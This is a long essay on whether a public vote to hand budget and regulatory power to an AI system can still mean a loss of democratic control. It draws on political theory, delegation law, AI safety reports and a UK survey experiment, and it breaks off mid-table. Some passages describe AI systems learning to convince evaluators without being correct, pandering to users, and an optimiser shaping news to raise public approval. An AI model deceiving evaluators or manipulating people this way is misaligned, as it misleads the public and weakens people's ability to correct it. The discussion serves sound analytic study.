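# Choosing to Be Governed by AI: Consent, Capture and the Loss of Democratic Control

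## A vote to be governed by an AI system: the question and five test cases

AI-managed governance is government in which an AI system that has legal authority and an objective makes public decisions, or settles them in practice. No country yet lets such a system set its national budget, but governments have begun to hand over smaller jobs, and Albania gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025. Political theorists have long asked how a people can give power to its rulers without losing it. AI gives the question a new form, because voters could approve the handover while elections, parliament and courts carry on.

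The question is whether a vote to be governed by an AI system can still be a loss of democratic control. Democratic control is the power of citizens, shared equally, to direct public decisions and to change them when they change their minds. Some people hold that a free vote settles the matter. Others judge a government by its results, and care little who or what decides as long as incomes rise and fewer people fall ill. A third group thinks that neither a vote nor good results is enough, because control over decisions may pass to a narrower interest, or to the system's own objective, while public institutions keep their outward form. This shift is called capture, and it can look much like consent from the outside.

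### What an optimising system does

An optimising system compares possible actions, predicts the results of each, and picks the one that scores highest on a given measure. To use one for government, people have to choose a target, such as median household income five years from now, and set limits, such as keeping public debt under 60% of national output and not cutting any basic pension. The target and limits together are the system's objective. People also have to decide the system's authority, which is the legal force of its choices. With the same objective, it could advise the finance minister or set the budget itself.

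An AI system gives no weight to anything its objective leaves out. Suppose budget A would raise median income by 2.1% and keep forty rural clinics open, while budget B would raise it by 2.2% and close them. If clinics appear in neither the target nor the limits, the system picks B without malfunctioning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour without malevolence.

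The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, calls this goal misspecification, meaning that the goal people give a system is only an imperfect stand-in for the one they meant. In one experiment it describes, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar case in which chatbots learn to pander to a user's opinions because their training rewarded what users approve of. Both findings are relevant to any government whose AI system aims for public approval.

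### Four levels of handing over

Engineers have graded automation for decades. The history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) starts with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled work under the sea. In the version that *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) uses, level one is a computer that gives no help and level ten a computer that decides everything by itself. Ten steps are more than a constitutional question needs. Four will do:

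1. The system advises. It proposes a budget, and ministers and parliament decide.
2. The system decides unless someone overrules it, and people seldom do. Each measure crosses an official's desk before it takes effect, and the official could stop it.
3. The system decides, subject to a workable override. Measures take effect at once. A human body can set them aside afterwards, and it has the staff, the information and the time to put something else in their place.
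4. The system decides, and there is no workable override. The law may forbid one, or it may allow one that nobody could carry out.

*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) calls level one government *through* algorithms, where software is a tool under human supervision. It calls the other three levels government *by* algorithms, where software now makes many of the decisions.

A low number of refusals at level two could mean that the officials read every measure and agree with it, or that they have stopped reading. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades software agents by the role left to the user, lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem when users only sign things off. At the top level of its scale, the user can only monitor the agent and switch it off in an emergency, and the open problem is what happens after that. For a system that sets a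 national budget, what happens after the switch is pressed determines whether it belongs at level three or level four.

### "Loss of control" in AI safety reports

A referendum can establish AI-managed governance without anyone breaking the country's rules for handing out power. Two more familiar dangers both involve getting around those rules. In the first, an AI system takes power against the will of the people in charge of it. In the second, a person takes power with the help of an AI system that obeys perfectly, so the danger comes from the person it obeys. For example, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

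Safety researchers use "loss of control" mostly for the first danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely on how likely this is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses the phrase for a system that diverges so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent or reverse the results. A system that voters approved, and that keeps to its statute, could never meet this definition, even if no one could stop it or reverse its decisions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), does not require the system to breach its authorised constraints.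 It refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which a people might lose through its own lawful choice.

In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed competing definitions of loss of control and found no agreed meaning. The definitions differ, for example, on whether the loss must be permanent. The researchers left human disempowerment out of their own classification because its nature is uncertain.

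Some of the literature covers control that people give away. A footnote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, the report's main concern, from passive loss, in which society comes to rely too much on AI for its decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts as loss of control both "passively ceding control" and the slow growth of AI's economic, cultural and governmental influence, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people ceding authority through a series of small decisions that seem sensible and each save time or money, rather than through a coup.

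Even these accounts fit a referendum only loosely. They describe gradual change, whereas a referendum is a single public decision. They are also about whether humans in general have kept control, while the democratic question is which humans have it. A system that promptly obeys one minister is under somebody's control, so it falls outside the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even though the voters may have lost their control.

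Permanence is another point of difference. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. They argue that delegation alone does not qualify, since people may keep their decision rights, their replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. That threshold is sensible for an existential catastrophe but too high here, because a loss of democratic control counts even if voters win it back after twenty years.

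### One referendum, five versions

An invented country with a parliament, courts and regular elections holds a referendum on whether an AI system should set the yearly budget and write regulations. The system's objective, printed on the ballot paper, is higher incomes and longer lives, within limits on tax and debt. The yes side wins with 62% of the vote. Elections continue, and parliament may overrule any of the system's measures by simple majority. The vote share and the rule on overruling are the same in all five cases below, but the circumstances differ.

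In the **open case**, voters choose among rival plans, including one that leaves the budget with the finance ministry. They get their information from newspapers, universities and a statistics office, none of which the system runs. The budget officials keep their jobs and still draft a full alternative budget every year. The system's authority expires after five years unless a new vote renews it. The handover is easiest to defend in this case. Anyone who thinks democratic control is lost even here must be objecting to something other than ignorance, pressure or lock-in.

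The **dependent case** starts from the same vote, but with no expiry date and no duty to keep the officials. The system does the work well, so the ministry lets its forecasters go and the universities stop training new ones. After ten years no official can draw up a budget. Parliament could still overrule the system, but it would have nothing to put in the budget's place. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same condition in whole economies: people lose the skills to reassert command, and switching the AI off becomes as disruptive as switching off a power grid. Nobody in the invented country planned this, and it would be hard to name the day it happened.

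In the **shaped case**, the system also selects the news that people see, and its objective rewards approval. It can raise approval by making people better off or by showing them stories that make them more content with things as they are, and an optimiser will use whichever mix works best. Polls might then show 80% support, all of it sincere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists a related problem as unsolved even for a single user: how to define someone's true goals when their preferences are malleable or incomplete.

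In the **forced case**, the government announces before the vote that districts that vote no will lose their pensions. The ballot is secret and the count is honest. Since the penalty falls on whole districts, a pensioner has to worry about her neighbours' votes as well as her own. Nobody can tell how many of the 62% who voted yes wanted the system and how many were protecting their pensions. After the vote, everything runs as in the open case.

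In the **tracking case**, the system's target changes to whatever the majority wants, which it infers each day from surveys, messages and spending rather than votes. If most people want cheaper trains in March and better care homes in April, they get both sooner than any cabinet could manage. Elections still take place, but the winners find that policy already matches what most voters want, and parliament has little reason to overrule the system.

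By law, all five countries are at level three. In practice, the dependent country has slid to level four, though its laws don't reflect this. The levels measure how much people have handed over, not why they agreed to it or what keeps them agreeing.

### The endorsement argument

A supporter of the handover can make the case in four premises:

1. A people keeps control when whoever or whatever holds power uses it on terms that the people freely authorised.
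2. A fair vote is free authorisation.
3. The people can still withdraw that authorisation.
4. Power that a people has freely authorised, and can withdraw, is legitimate.

If all four premises hold, AI-managed governance that voters adopt in a fair vote is neither a loss of democratic control nor illegitimate. This is the endorsement argument, and none of its premises is unusual.

Premise 1 describes how representative government already works. In most democracies, citizens elect the people who write the terms on which central banks set interest rates and agencies approve medicines. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), which draws on early modern Reformed political thought, makes lawful delegation by the governed the first principle for any algorithmic power. By that standard, a budget system approved by referendum has a much stronger initial claim to legitimacy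 than a welfare algorithm nobody voted on.

The case for premise 2 is that people disagree, so waiting for unanimity would mean never deciding, and a majority vote at least gives every voter the same weight. Countries have used referendums to adopt constitutions and to join or leave unions. Anyone who would set this result aside has to explain who else had the standing to decide. But the premise depends heavily on what "fair" means. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that legitimate authority originates in consent, and that consent requires a practical capacity to understand, engage with and shape the arrangements. Where people lack that capacity, they appear to consent only because they have no alternatives.

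Premise 3 is a factual claim about a particular country. It holds in law in all five versions. A simple majority is a lower threshold than most constitutional changes require, and a party that promises to switch the system off can stand at the next election.

Elected governments can seldom show more than premise 4 requires. They won a vote, and they can lose the next one. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* also requires representative communities with the standing to consent, contest or refuse, and a parliament with the right to overrule the AI system seems to meet that requirement.

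A government has legitimacy in fact when people believe it has the right to rule, and legitimacy in right when it has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* calls the first the descriptive sense and credits the sociologist Max Weber with a very influential account of it. A survey of beliefs can measure legitimacy in fact but can't by itself establish legitimacy in right, which is what Premise 4 concerns. The 62% is evidence of legitimacy in fact on the day of the vote, and the shaped case might well score highest of the five on a later survey.

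The two halves of the conclusion also rest on different premises. Premises 1 and 2 are enough for "no loss of control", and neither concerns whether anyone can take the power back. The claim of legitimacy needs premises 2, 3 and 4. A critic can therefore accept one half and reject the other. For instance, a critic could hold that a people has the right to vote away its control but loses that control by doing so.

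## What democratic control is, and how it differs from good results

Whether that critic is right depends on premise 1, which holds that a people keeps control when whoever has power uses it on terms the people freely authorised. The slave contract of ancient Rome is an awkward case for this premise. A foreigner who wanted to live in Rome could agree to become a slave in return for passage there. He accepted the terms more or less voluntarily, and his master might honour them for life, but from then on the master decided what he could do. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2019) uses this contract to show that agreeing to enter a relationship does not protect a person from domination within it.

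A parliament that can overrule its budget system is in a much better position than a Roman slave, but the example still shows that authorising a power is different from controlling it. Premise 1 conflates the two. Economists study the same gap between a delegate's instructions and conduct in principal-agent theory. To test the premise, we need to define control.

### Influence with a direction

According to Pettit (2012), in *Democratic influence*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, people control a government only if they influence what it does and their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. People can have influence without pushing the government in a particular direction. Depositors in a bank run, for example, may wreck a government's budget within a week without steering it toward any outcome.

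Pettit also sets three conditions on the influence. Each citizen must have an equal share of it, it must work, and it must be "unconditioned", meaning that it doesn't depend on the willingness of the government or anyone else to go along with it. The book's next chapter, *Democratic control* (2012), matches institutions and habits to these conditions: individuals can contest decisions that affect them, citizens are ready to resist a government that ignores them, and the channels of influence are insulated from private lobbies and electoral pressures.

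The requirement that influence be unconditional is the easiest to overlook when things go well. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. The users influenced the outcome in the direction they wanted, but they had no vote, and OpenAI decided whether to listen. Dai and colleagues add that relying on online complaints favours faults that make good social media posts. A fault that harms only a few people, in a way nobody finds funny or shocking, may never reach the company, so the users' influence was unequal as well as conditional.

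Equal votes don't guarantee equal influence. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) discusses the "sticky minority", a group, such as a religious or ethnic minority, that the majority repeatedly outvotes. Such minorities are one reason to give individuals a way to contest decisions between elections. Pettit wants control to be shared widely enough that people on the losing side of a decision have no ground for resentment. They can attribute the result to bad luck rather than to a government that was never going to consider their views.

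### The master who never interferes

Pettit works in the republican tradition, which goes back to the defenders of the Roman Republic. In this tradition, freedom means not being subject to another's unchecked power. A slave with a kind master may be allowed to do whatever he likes, but the master could start interfering tomorrow, and the slave could do nothing about it. Republicans call this domination and consider the slave unfree even if the master never interferes.

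The same idea applies to whole peoples. In 1766 the British Parliament gave way to American complaints and repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the colonies. It also passed the Declaratory Act, which asserted Parliament's full authority to make laws binding the colonies. The colonists now had the tax policy they wanted, but Pettit writes that many were enraged by the claim that Parliament could impose whatever it liked next time.

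Pettit concludes that benefits alone can't make a government legitimate, because a benevolent despot could supply them. He thinks a virtuous ruler would be more reliable than one who is just well disposed at the moment, but still not good enough. Virtuous people can become corrupt or have weak moments, and the citizens would still depend on the ruler's goodwill lasting. Pettit admits that his objection would lose its force against rulers who could never lose their virtue, but he calls that supposition fantastical.

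A supporter of AI-managed governance could reply, with some force, that software with a fixed objective is close to being such a ruler, since it takes no bribes and has no interest in its place in history. But the same objective that keeps the system from going astray also keeps citizens from redirecting it, unless they can change the objective. If only the ministry or the supplier can change it, they have unchecked power, and they are as corruptible as anyone else.

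Pettit briefly discusses a state directed by a robot that has no will of its own and is designed to do everything citizens might wish. He rejects it for two reasons. The first is that even an ideally designed robot couldn't keep the law up to date as technology, culture and people's sense of their own interests changed. This objection looks weaker now than it did in 2019, and the system in the tracking case updates its target every day. The second reason applies however capable the robot is. Somebody has to decide to install it, and citizens need some way to reconsider that decision and act on their conclusion. Otherwise, later generations live under the will of the people who installed it.

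### Ninety matches out of a hundred

Congruence is the match between what a government does and what most people want, whatever the cause. Political scientists can measure it by comparing polls with policies. Control is harder to observe because it is visible only when people want something different.

Arden and Brill are two invented countries. In both, policy matches majority opinion on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. In Arden this is because parties that ignore the voters lose their seats. In Brill a few families run everything, and they happen to want much the same things as everyone else. Then the majority in each country reverses its opinion on only the 90 matched questions. Arden's government changes 80 of the 90 policies within one term, while Brill's changes five.

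| | Arden | Brill |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that match majority opinion at the start | 90 | 90 |
| Policies changed within a term of the reversal | 80 | 5 |
| Policies that match majority opinion afterwards | 80 | 5 |

A poll taken before the reversal would have shown no difference between the two countries. Brill's people had congruence without control, so they lost congruence as soon as they needed control to keep it.

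No real electorate changes its mind on 90 questions at once, so a researcher would have to look at the few on which opinion has changed. Nor should every unchanged policy count against Arden. If its courts blocked some changes because those changes would have taken basic rights from a minority, the courts were protecting that minority's equal share of control.

A bigger limitation is that a ruler can do well on the test without being under the public's control. Imagine a third country, Corry, whose king loves to be popular. He reads the polls and changes 85 of the 90 policies, more than Arden does. But if he stops caring what people think, they have no way to make him change the next one. He is a benevolent master whose responsiveness depends on his mood. The difference between Corry and Arden would show only on a question where the ruler wanted to refuse.

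### Multivac and the tracking case

Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955) describes an extreme case of congruence. A supercomputer called Multivac holds almost all the information there is about the country. Each election year it picks one citizen, interviews him briefly, and works out from his answers how the whole election would have gone, so nobody else votes.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, ask why a machine like this shouldn't replace voting. The question is fair, because a ballot records only one choice between a few bundles of policies every few years and leaves out how strongly anyone feels. Existing tools go further. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, has people rate some of each other's opinions and then infers how they would have rated the rest, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80%. Revel and Pénigaud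 also cite a study that simulated individuals from interviews lasting several hours and modelled their behaviour with 85% accuracy.

Part of their answer is that there is no single popular will for the machine to find. They give an example with seven voters and three options, which can be recast as three uses for a budget surplus. Four voters rank trains first, care homes second and tax cuts third. Two rank care homes first, then tax cuts, then trains. The last ranks tax cuts first, then care homes, then trains. Two reasonable voting rules produce different winners. If only first choices count, trains win with four of the seven votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, care homes beat trains by nine points to eight.

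The tracking system is meant to do whatever the majority wants, which here seems to be trains. With other rankings, though, one majority could prefer trains to care homes, another care homes to tax cuts, and a third tax cuts to trains. No option would then beat both of the others, and somebody would have to choose a rule for deciding among them. Somebody also has to choose what counts as evidence of what people want. The system learns partly from what people spend, and rich households spend more than poor ones, so it could give some citizens several times the weight of others without anyone intending it.

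Revel and Pénigaud make three further arguments against giving such a system binding power. Hardly anyone could check how a language model weighs what they tell it, whereas everyone can see how a vote treats people equally. A model also can't answer for its decisions as an official can, because it produces plausible reasons for whatever it has done. And if people come to believe that the system's judgement is superior to their own, nobody will feel qualified to resist it. Opacity is a real problem, but better tools for inspecting models might reduce it, and few voters today could explain how their finance ministry arrives at a budget. The argument about resistance seems more durable, because it gets stronger as the system improves.

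They also argue that a gap between government and people is useful. Opponents can point out when a government plainly falls short of what people want, but if it can credibly claim to embody what people want, anyone who objects appears to be arguing with the people. So they worry less about a lack of congruence than about a claim of congruence that nobody can contest. They would keep such tools only as compasses, the first of the four levels of handing over.

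In the short story in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018), a woman called Sylvia has a "voting avatar", a software agent that follows public debates and votes for her. She ignores its messages most days, but one night she notices that it suggests voting against extra visas for refugees from the Mars colonies, because she had looked at some dubious websites out of curiosity a few days earlier. The tracking system would learn from the same kind of data and could make the same mistake. But Sylvia can see her avatar's proposed vote, and nobody else may give it instructions. In the tracking country, a single inference covers everybody, and no citizen has an individual setting to correct.

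An earlier Asimov story, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), comes closer to AI-managed governance. Four Machines advise the officials who run the world economy, and the officials are free to ignore the advice. But the Machines learn which managers tend to depart from their instructions and allow for it in the next set, so the economy ends up where the Machines were taking it anyway. The officials have influence, in the sense that their choices change what the Machines do next, but they have lost direction of the economy. The arrangement is therefore nearer to level four in practice, although it is formally level one.

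Whatever control the tracking country's citizens have over their government comes from parliament's power to overrule the system. On the reversal test, the system might change all 90 policies within weeks, but that is Corry's kind of responsiveness, and it lasts only while the target and the method of inference stay the same. If parliament could still overrule a system that had stopped tracking, the people have control in reserve, however well or badly the system reads their wishes. The danger is that nobody has had a reason to use that power for years. Pettit relies on citizens who are ready to resist, and people who have always got what they wanted quickly may not be good at resisting.

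### Does control matter if the results are good?

There are broadly three positions on all this.

Some people think that democratic control is congruence, which leaves out people's ability to do something when policy stops matching their wishes. On this view, the point of democracy is that people live under the policies they want, and elections are a clumsy way of bringing that about. Most citizens have never influenced a law and don't expect to. If policy matches their wishes this year, and keeps matching as their wishes change, it's hard to say what more they could ask for. This is the best case for the tracking system. Requiring policy to keep matching deals with Brill but not with Corry, because a promise that it will keep matching is only as good as people's ability to act when it stops.

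Pettit's side holds that control is the capacity to change course. This explains the colonists' anger in 1766 and why people want elections even when they are happy with the government. The view's weakness is that a capacity can go unused for decades, so it can be hard to tell whether it still exists. Maintaining it also costs money, since a country that keeps a second team of budget officials in case it needs them has to pay for work that mostly goes unused.

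The third position is that control matters only for its results. Estlund (2014), in his review of *On the People's Terms*, suggests an analogy that supports it. Being unprotected against deadly diseases is bad only because of what the diseases would do. Perhaps being in someone's power is likewise bad only because of what they might do with it. If so, a system that reliably makes people richer and healthier would leave little to complain about. Joseph Raz's account of authority is related because its test is whether people act better on their own reasons by following an authority's directives than by deciding for themselves.

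Estlund considers a possible reply, that being in another person's power, unlike being exposed to a disease, is a relationship between people in which one has higher status than the other. He still finds it hard to see why that status would trouble anyone if interference were harmless in itself. The reply is weaker for AI in one respect, because few people would feel that a budget program had a higher social rank than theirs, but it is just as strong when applied to the people who choose the program's objective.

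Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want control, because the objective may leave out something that matters, like the rural clinics, and somebody has to be able to correct it. How much control they should want depends on how likely a fault is and how much harm it would do before anyone fixed it. A person who thought the risk was tiny might reasonably accept very little control. This reasoning supports the view that losing control can be worth it, but not the endorsement argument's claim that there was no loss.

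### A loss compared with what?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that voters have very little control to lose. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) compared policy outcomes on 1,779 questions with the views of average Americans, richer Americans and organised interest groups. After accounting for the views of richer Americans and interest groups, it found that the views of average citizens had almost no measurable effect on policy. Average citizens often got what they wanted, but mostly when richer people wanted it too. If this is right, the United States is uncomfortably close to Brill.

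Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine questions in ten. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often than middle-income Americans. This makes the original finding look less bleak, but it also shows that we can learn little about control from questions on which everybody agrees.

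In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that most people vote out of group loyalty, and that they punish governments for things no government controls, such as droughts and a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916. If they are right, voters influence government without giving it much direction, which is the other half of Pettit's definition. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the shark attacks in 2018 and found little evidence that they had affected the vote, but the argument about group loyalty doesn't depend on that case.

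Estlund raises a more basic problem. Even in a perfectly fair democracy of many millions, each person's share of control is tiny, and a single vote is unlikely to change anything. He calls this the problem of the wrong controller, because collective control of the government doesn't give any one person control of it. To someone who will be ruled either way, it may not be obvious why rule by a machine is worse than rule by millions of strangers. One answer he considers is that an equal share, however small, could help to justify collective power. Under majority rule, everyone has the same right to take part, so no fixed group ranks above the rest. A system whose objective only a few people can change lacks that equality.

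The sensible baseline for judging a loss of control is what the same voters could do the day before the handover. Pettit says that even the best of today's democracies would need many amendments to meet his standard. If the baseline were an ideal democracy, every existing government would count as a loss of control, and the phrase would be useless for judging a referendum on AI. Suppose that a majority which reversed its opinion on 90 policies could have got 30 of them changed within a term under the old finance ministry. If it can get only five changed under the AI system, the country has lost control, even though its control was already limited.

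The number of policies voters can change could also go up, most plausibly in the open case, with its rival budget and five-year expiry. If lobbyists had been quietly writing parts of the old budget, voters might now be able to change 50 policies instead of 30. The sceptic is right that this would be a gain, and anyone who opposes AI-managed governance on democratic grounds should admit that it could happen. But even weak control has value beyond those 30 policies, because voters can use it to get more control, which they couldn't do if they could change nothing. For instance, they can elect a party that promises to limit lobbying.

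Premise 1 is therefore false as it stands. A people can authorise the terms on which a system uses power and still lose control, if it can no longer change those terms. A plausible version of the premise is that a people keeps control when power is used on terms that it freely authorised *and can still change in practice*. With that addition, the endorsement argument needs premise 3 as well as premises 1 and 2 to show that there is no loss of control. A legal right to withdraw the authorisation won't be enough, since the dependent country has that right but, after ten years, has nobody left who can write a budget.

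## Delegating a decision and giving it up

A country delegates a decision when it hands it over but can still judge the work, correct it and take the decision back, and it abdicates the decision when it doesn't keep that ability. By its tenth year, the dependent country has abdicated its budget. Democracies delegate constantly, and in most countries voters can't dismiss central bankers, medicines regulators or judges. A supporter of AI-managed governance can reasonably ask why a budget system should face a harder test than a central bank.

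### Why voters put up with central bankers

Drawing on his years at the Bank of England, Tucker (2018) argues in *Unelected Power* that some decisions should go to unelected officials because politicians find some promises hard to keep. He thinks this is a better reason than expertise, the usual justification, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. A government may promise low inflation, but before an election it gains from cutting interest rates, because the boom comes before prices rise. Businesses and unions expect this and raise prices and wages in advance. A central banker who never stands for election, and whose reputation depends on stable prices, can make the same promise and be believed.

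In his essay for the Regulatory Review, The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker concedes that every part of government has trouble keeping promises, so this reason alone would justify delegating nearly everything. His book therefore sets seven conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. In plain words, a legislature should hand a policy to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

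1. it can specify the goal;
2. people's preferences about the matter are fairly stable, and the matter is a major cost to society;
3. politicians would struggle to commit to a settled policy;
4. the agency's tools are likely to work, and there are experts outside the agency;
5. the agency won't make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power;
6. the legislature is able to oversee both the agency and the arrangement itself;
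7. society can give the agency's leaders enough esteem to hold them to the goal.

The budget system from the referendum meets some of these conditions. Anyone can check whether incomes and lifespans have risen, and politicians tend to overspend before elections. But the ballot paper didn't rank the two targets, and Tucker wants multiple goals ranked in strict order so that an agency doesn't decide how much of one to give up for another. Outside experts still exist in the open case but are gone in the dependent case. All five versions fail the fifth condition, because a budget is largely a set of decisions about who pays and who benefits. Tucker's examples of what not to delegate are tax and social security.

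The condition about esteem has no obvious counterpart for software, which cannot lose standing among colleagues the way a central banker who lets inflation rise does. The condition would have to apply to whoever can change the software's objective, possibly a supplier's employees whom the public has never heard of.

Tucker designed his conditions for agencies that politicians can't direct from day to day, whereas parliament in the invented country can overrule the system by simple majority. As long as members can do so in practice, the system is closer to a government department than to a central bank, and it may be acceptable for it to make choices about distribution. If parliament gradually loses that power, the system becomes as insulated as a central bank while doing a job that no country gives its central bank. Courts are an even weaker precedent, because the budget system writes regulations,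 and Tucker accepts the need to judge individual cases fairly as a reason for independence but not as a reason for power to issue rules.

Even the case for delegating monetary policy may not last. Tucker quotes the economist Larry Summers, who wrote to him in 2017 that the old argument for central bank independence loses its force when inflation is too low rather than too high. Tucker disagrees, because he thinks politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008. Whoever is right, the reasons for a delegation can change after the law has passed, so Tucker would have the elected assembly decide whether to maintain, amend or repeal each arrangement. The assembly could take back control of interest rates, because the finance ministry could hire economists from banks and universities to set them.

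### Lessons from American law

US courts apply a much looser test. Congress may let an agency make rules if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* calls this doctrine "remarkably lax" and says the Supreme Court has used it to strike down a statute only twice, both times in 1935. The Court rejected the challenge in *Consumers’ Research* by six votes to three in June 2025 (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund*, 2025). Part of the dispute concerned a private company that helped the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, run a fund. According to The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change*, the lower court doubted that the regulator, rather than the company, was making the decisions. The Supreme Court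 found that the regulator had kept ultimate authority.

Whether a minister who uses an AI system to draft budgets has delegated the decision or given it up depends on what the minister does with the drafts. The system's objective, to raise incomes within a debt limit, would probably pass the intelligible-principle test, since it is more precise than the "just and reasonable" charges that one US energy regulator has to secure. But the test concerns only the instructions in the statute, so a country that had become dependent on the system would pass it as easily in year ten as on the day of the handover.

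American law also relies on dismissal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove the commissioners of independent agencies at will, overruling a precedent from 1935 (Troutman Energy Report, *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies*, 2026). In a companion case it kept removal protection for Federal Reserve governors. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) traces this exception to a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. A new budget system would have no such tradition, so the president could presumably dismiss the officials in charge of it at will. That would keep an elected person responsible for the system but also make it easier for one person to redirect it.

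Before those rulings, Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looked to administrative law, which governs agencies, for rules on when to delegate to AI. He writes about regulating AI, but most of his lessons also apply to budgets. Agencies know more than the legislatures that create them but can drift from their purpose, so the law both empowers and restrains them. It limits what Congress can delegate, and Caputo suggests reserving some decisions, such as thresholds for critical risks, for humans or for AI under close human direction. Judges who can't tell whether a technical decision is correct can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. People affected by a rule can comment before it takes effect, which also gives the agency local knowledge.

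Caputo adds that relying on someone more competent isn't always a mistake, since Congress would have to rebuild itself entirely to do the agencies' work. His rule about reasons may be the hardest to transfer to AI because, as Revel and Pénigaud objected, a language model can produce plausible reasons for whatever it has done. Caputo thinks research on how models work internally could eventually give people more assurance about an AI system's reasons than they have about an official's. Until it does, a parliament would be accepting explanations it can't verify.

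### Judging, correcting and taking back

Economists use principal-agent theory to describe the common problem in delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it, whose aims may differ, and whose work the principal can't fully watch. A homeowner who hires a roofer can see whether the roof leaks but not how he fixed the tiles. She can inspect what is visible, withhold payment or hire somebody else, but her position is weak if there is no other roofer in town.

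*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies principal-agent theory to AI. Software has no selfish interests, but biased training data or a badly specified objective can pull its decisions away from what the principal wanted. The theory assumes that the principal sets the terms, but governments that buy from outside suppliers have less control over them, and governments that have lost their own experts have less still. The paper also draws on work by Kenneth Abbott and others on a dilemma between competence and control. Principals want a capable agent, but one far more capable than they are is hard to monitor or overrule.

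A budget system would also be at the end of a chain in which voters instruct parliament, parliament instructs the ministry, and the ministry pays a supplier. *New development* (2026), an article on AI agents in government, describes "delegation drift" between officials and AI systems, between senior officials and subordinates who use AI, and between governments and private developers. An instruction can therefore be distorted several times before it reaches the software.

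Wuttke and colleagues name three tensions in delegating to AI. Assessability is whether anyone can understand and evaluate the decisions. Contestability is whether people can challenge them and get them changed. Dependency is the loss of alternatives that makes the delegation hard to reverse. These correspond closely to the three abilities that separate delegation from abdication: judging decisions, correcting them and taking back the power to make them. Doing well on two of the three isn't enough, since a tax office could explain every decision and hear every appeal but still be unable to work without its software.

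Assessability may be easier to secure than it looks. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) concludes that meaningful disclosure is possible even for algorithms that are technically inscrutable. For example, a ministry could publish a system's past forecasts next to what happened, even if no one knew how the system made them. However, more disclosure would not address dependency.

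### A British experiment on feeling in control

Wuttke and colleagues ran a survey experiment in the UK to find out how people react to these tensions. They recruited 1,201 people from Prolific, an online panel, and analysed the answers of 1,198. The sample resembled the UK population in its mix of ages, sexes and political affiliations. Each participant read three short vignettes, one each on tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, and was randomly assigned one of five versions of each.

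One version described human officials doing the work, often slowly and inconsistently. Another described AI doing it faster and more consistently. The other three each repeated the favourable account of AI and added a paragraph about dependency, contestability or assessability. In the dependency version of the tax vignette, the authority had laid off many auditors. When the system then made errors with self-employed people's returns, none of the remaining staff had the expertise to find the cause. After each vignette, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7, and said whether the state should use more or less AI.

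| Version | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

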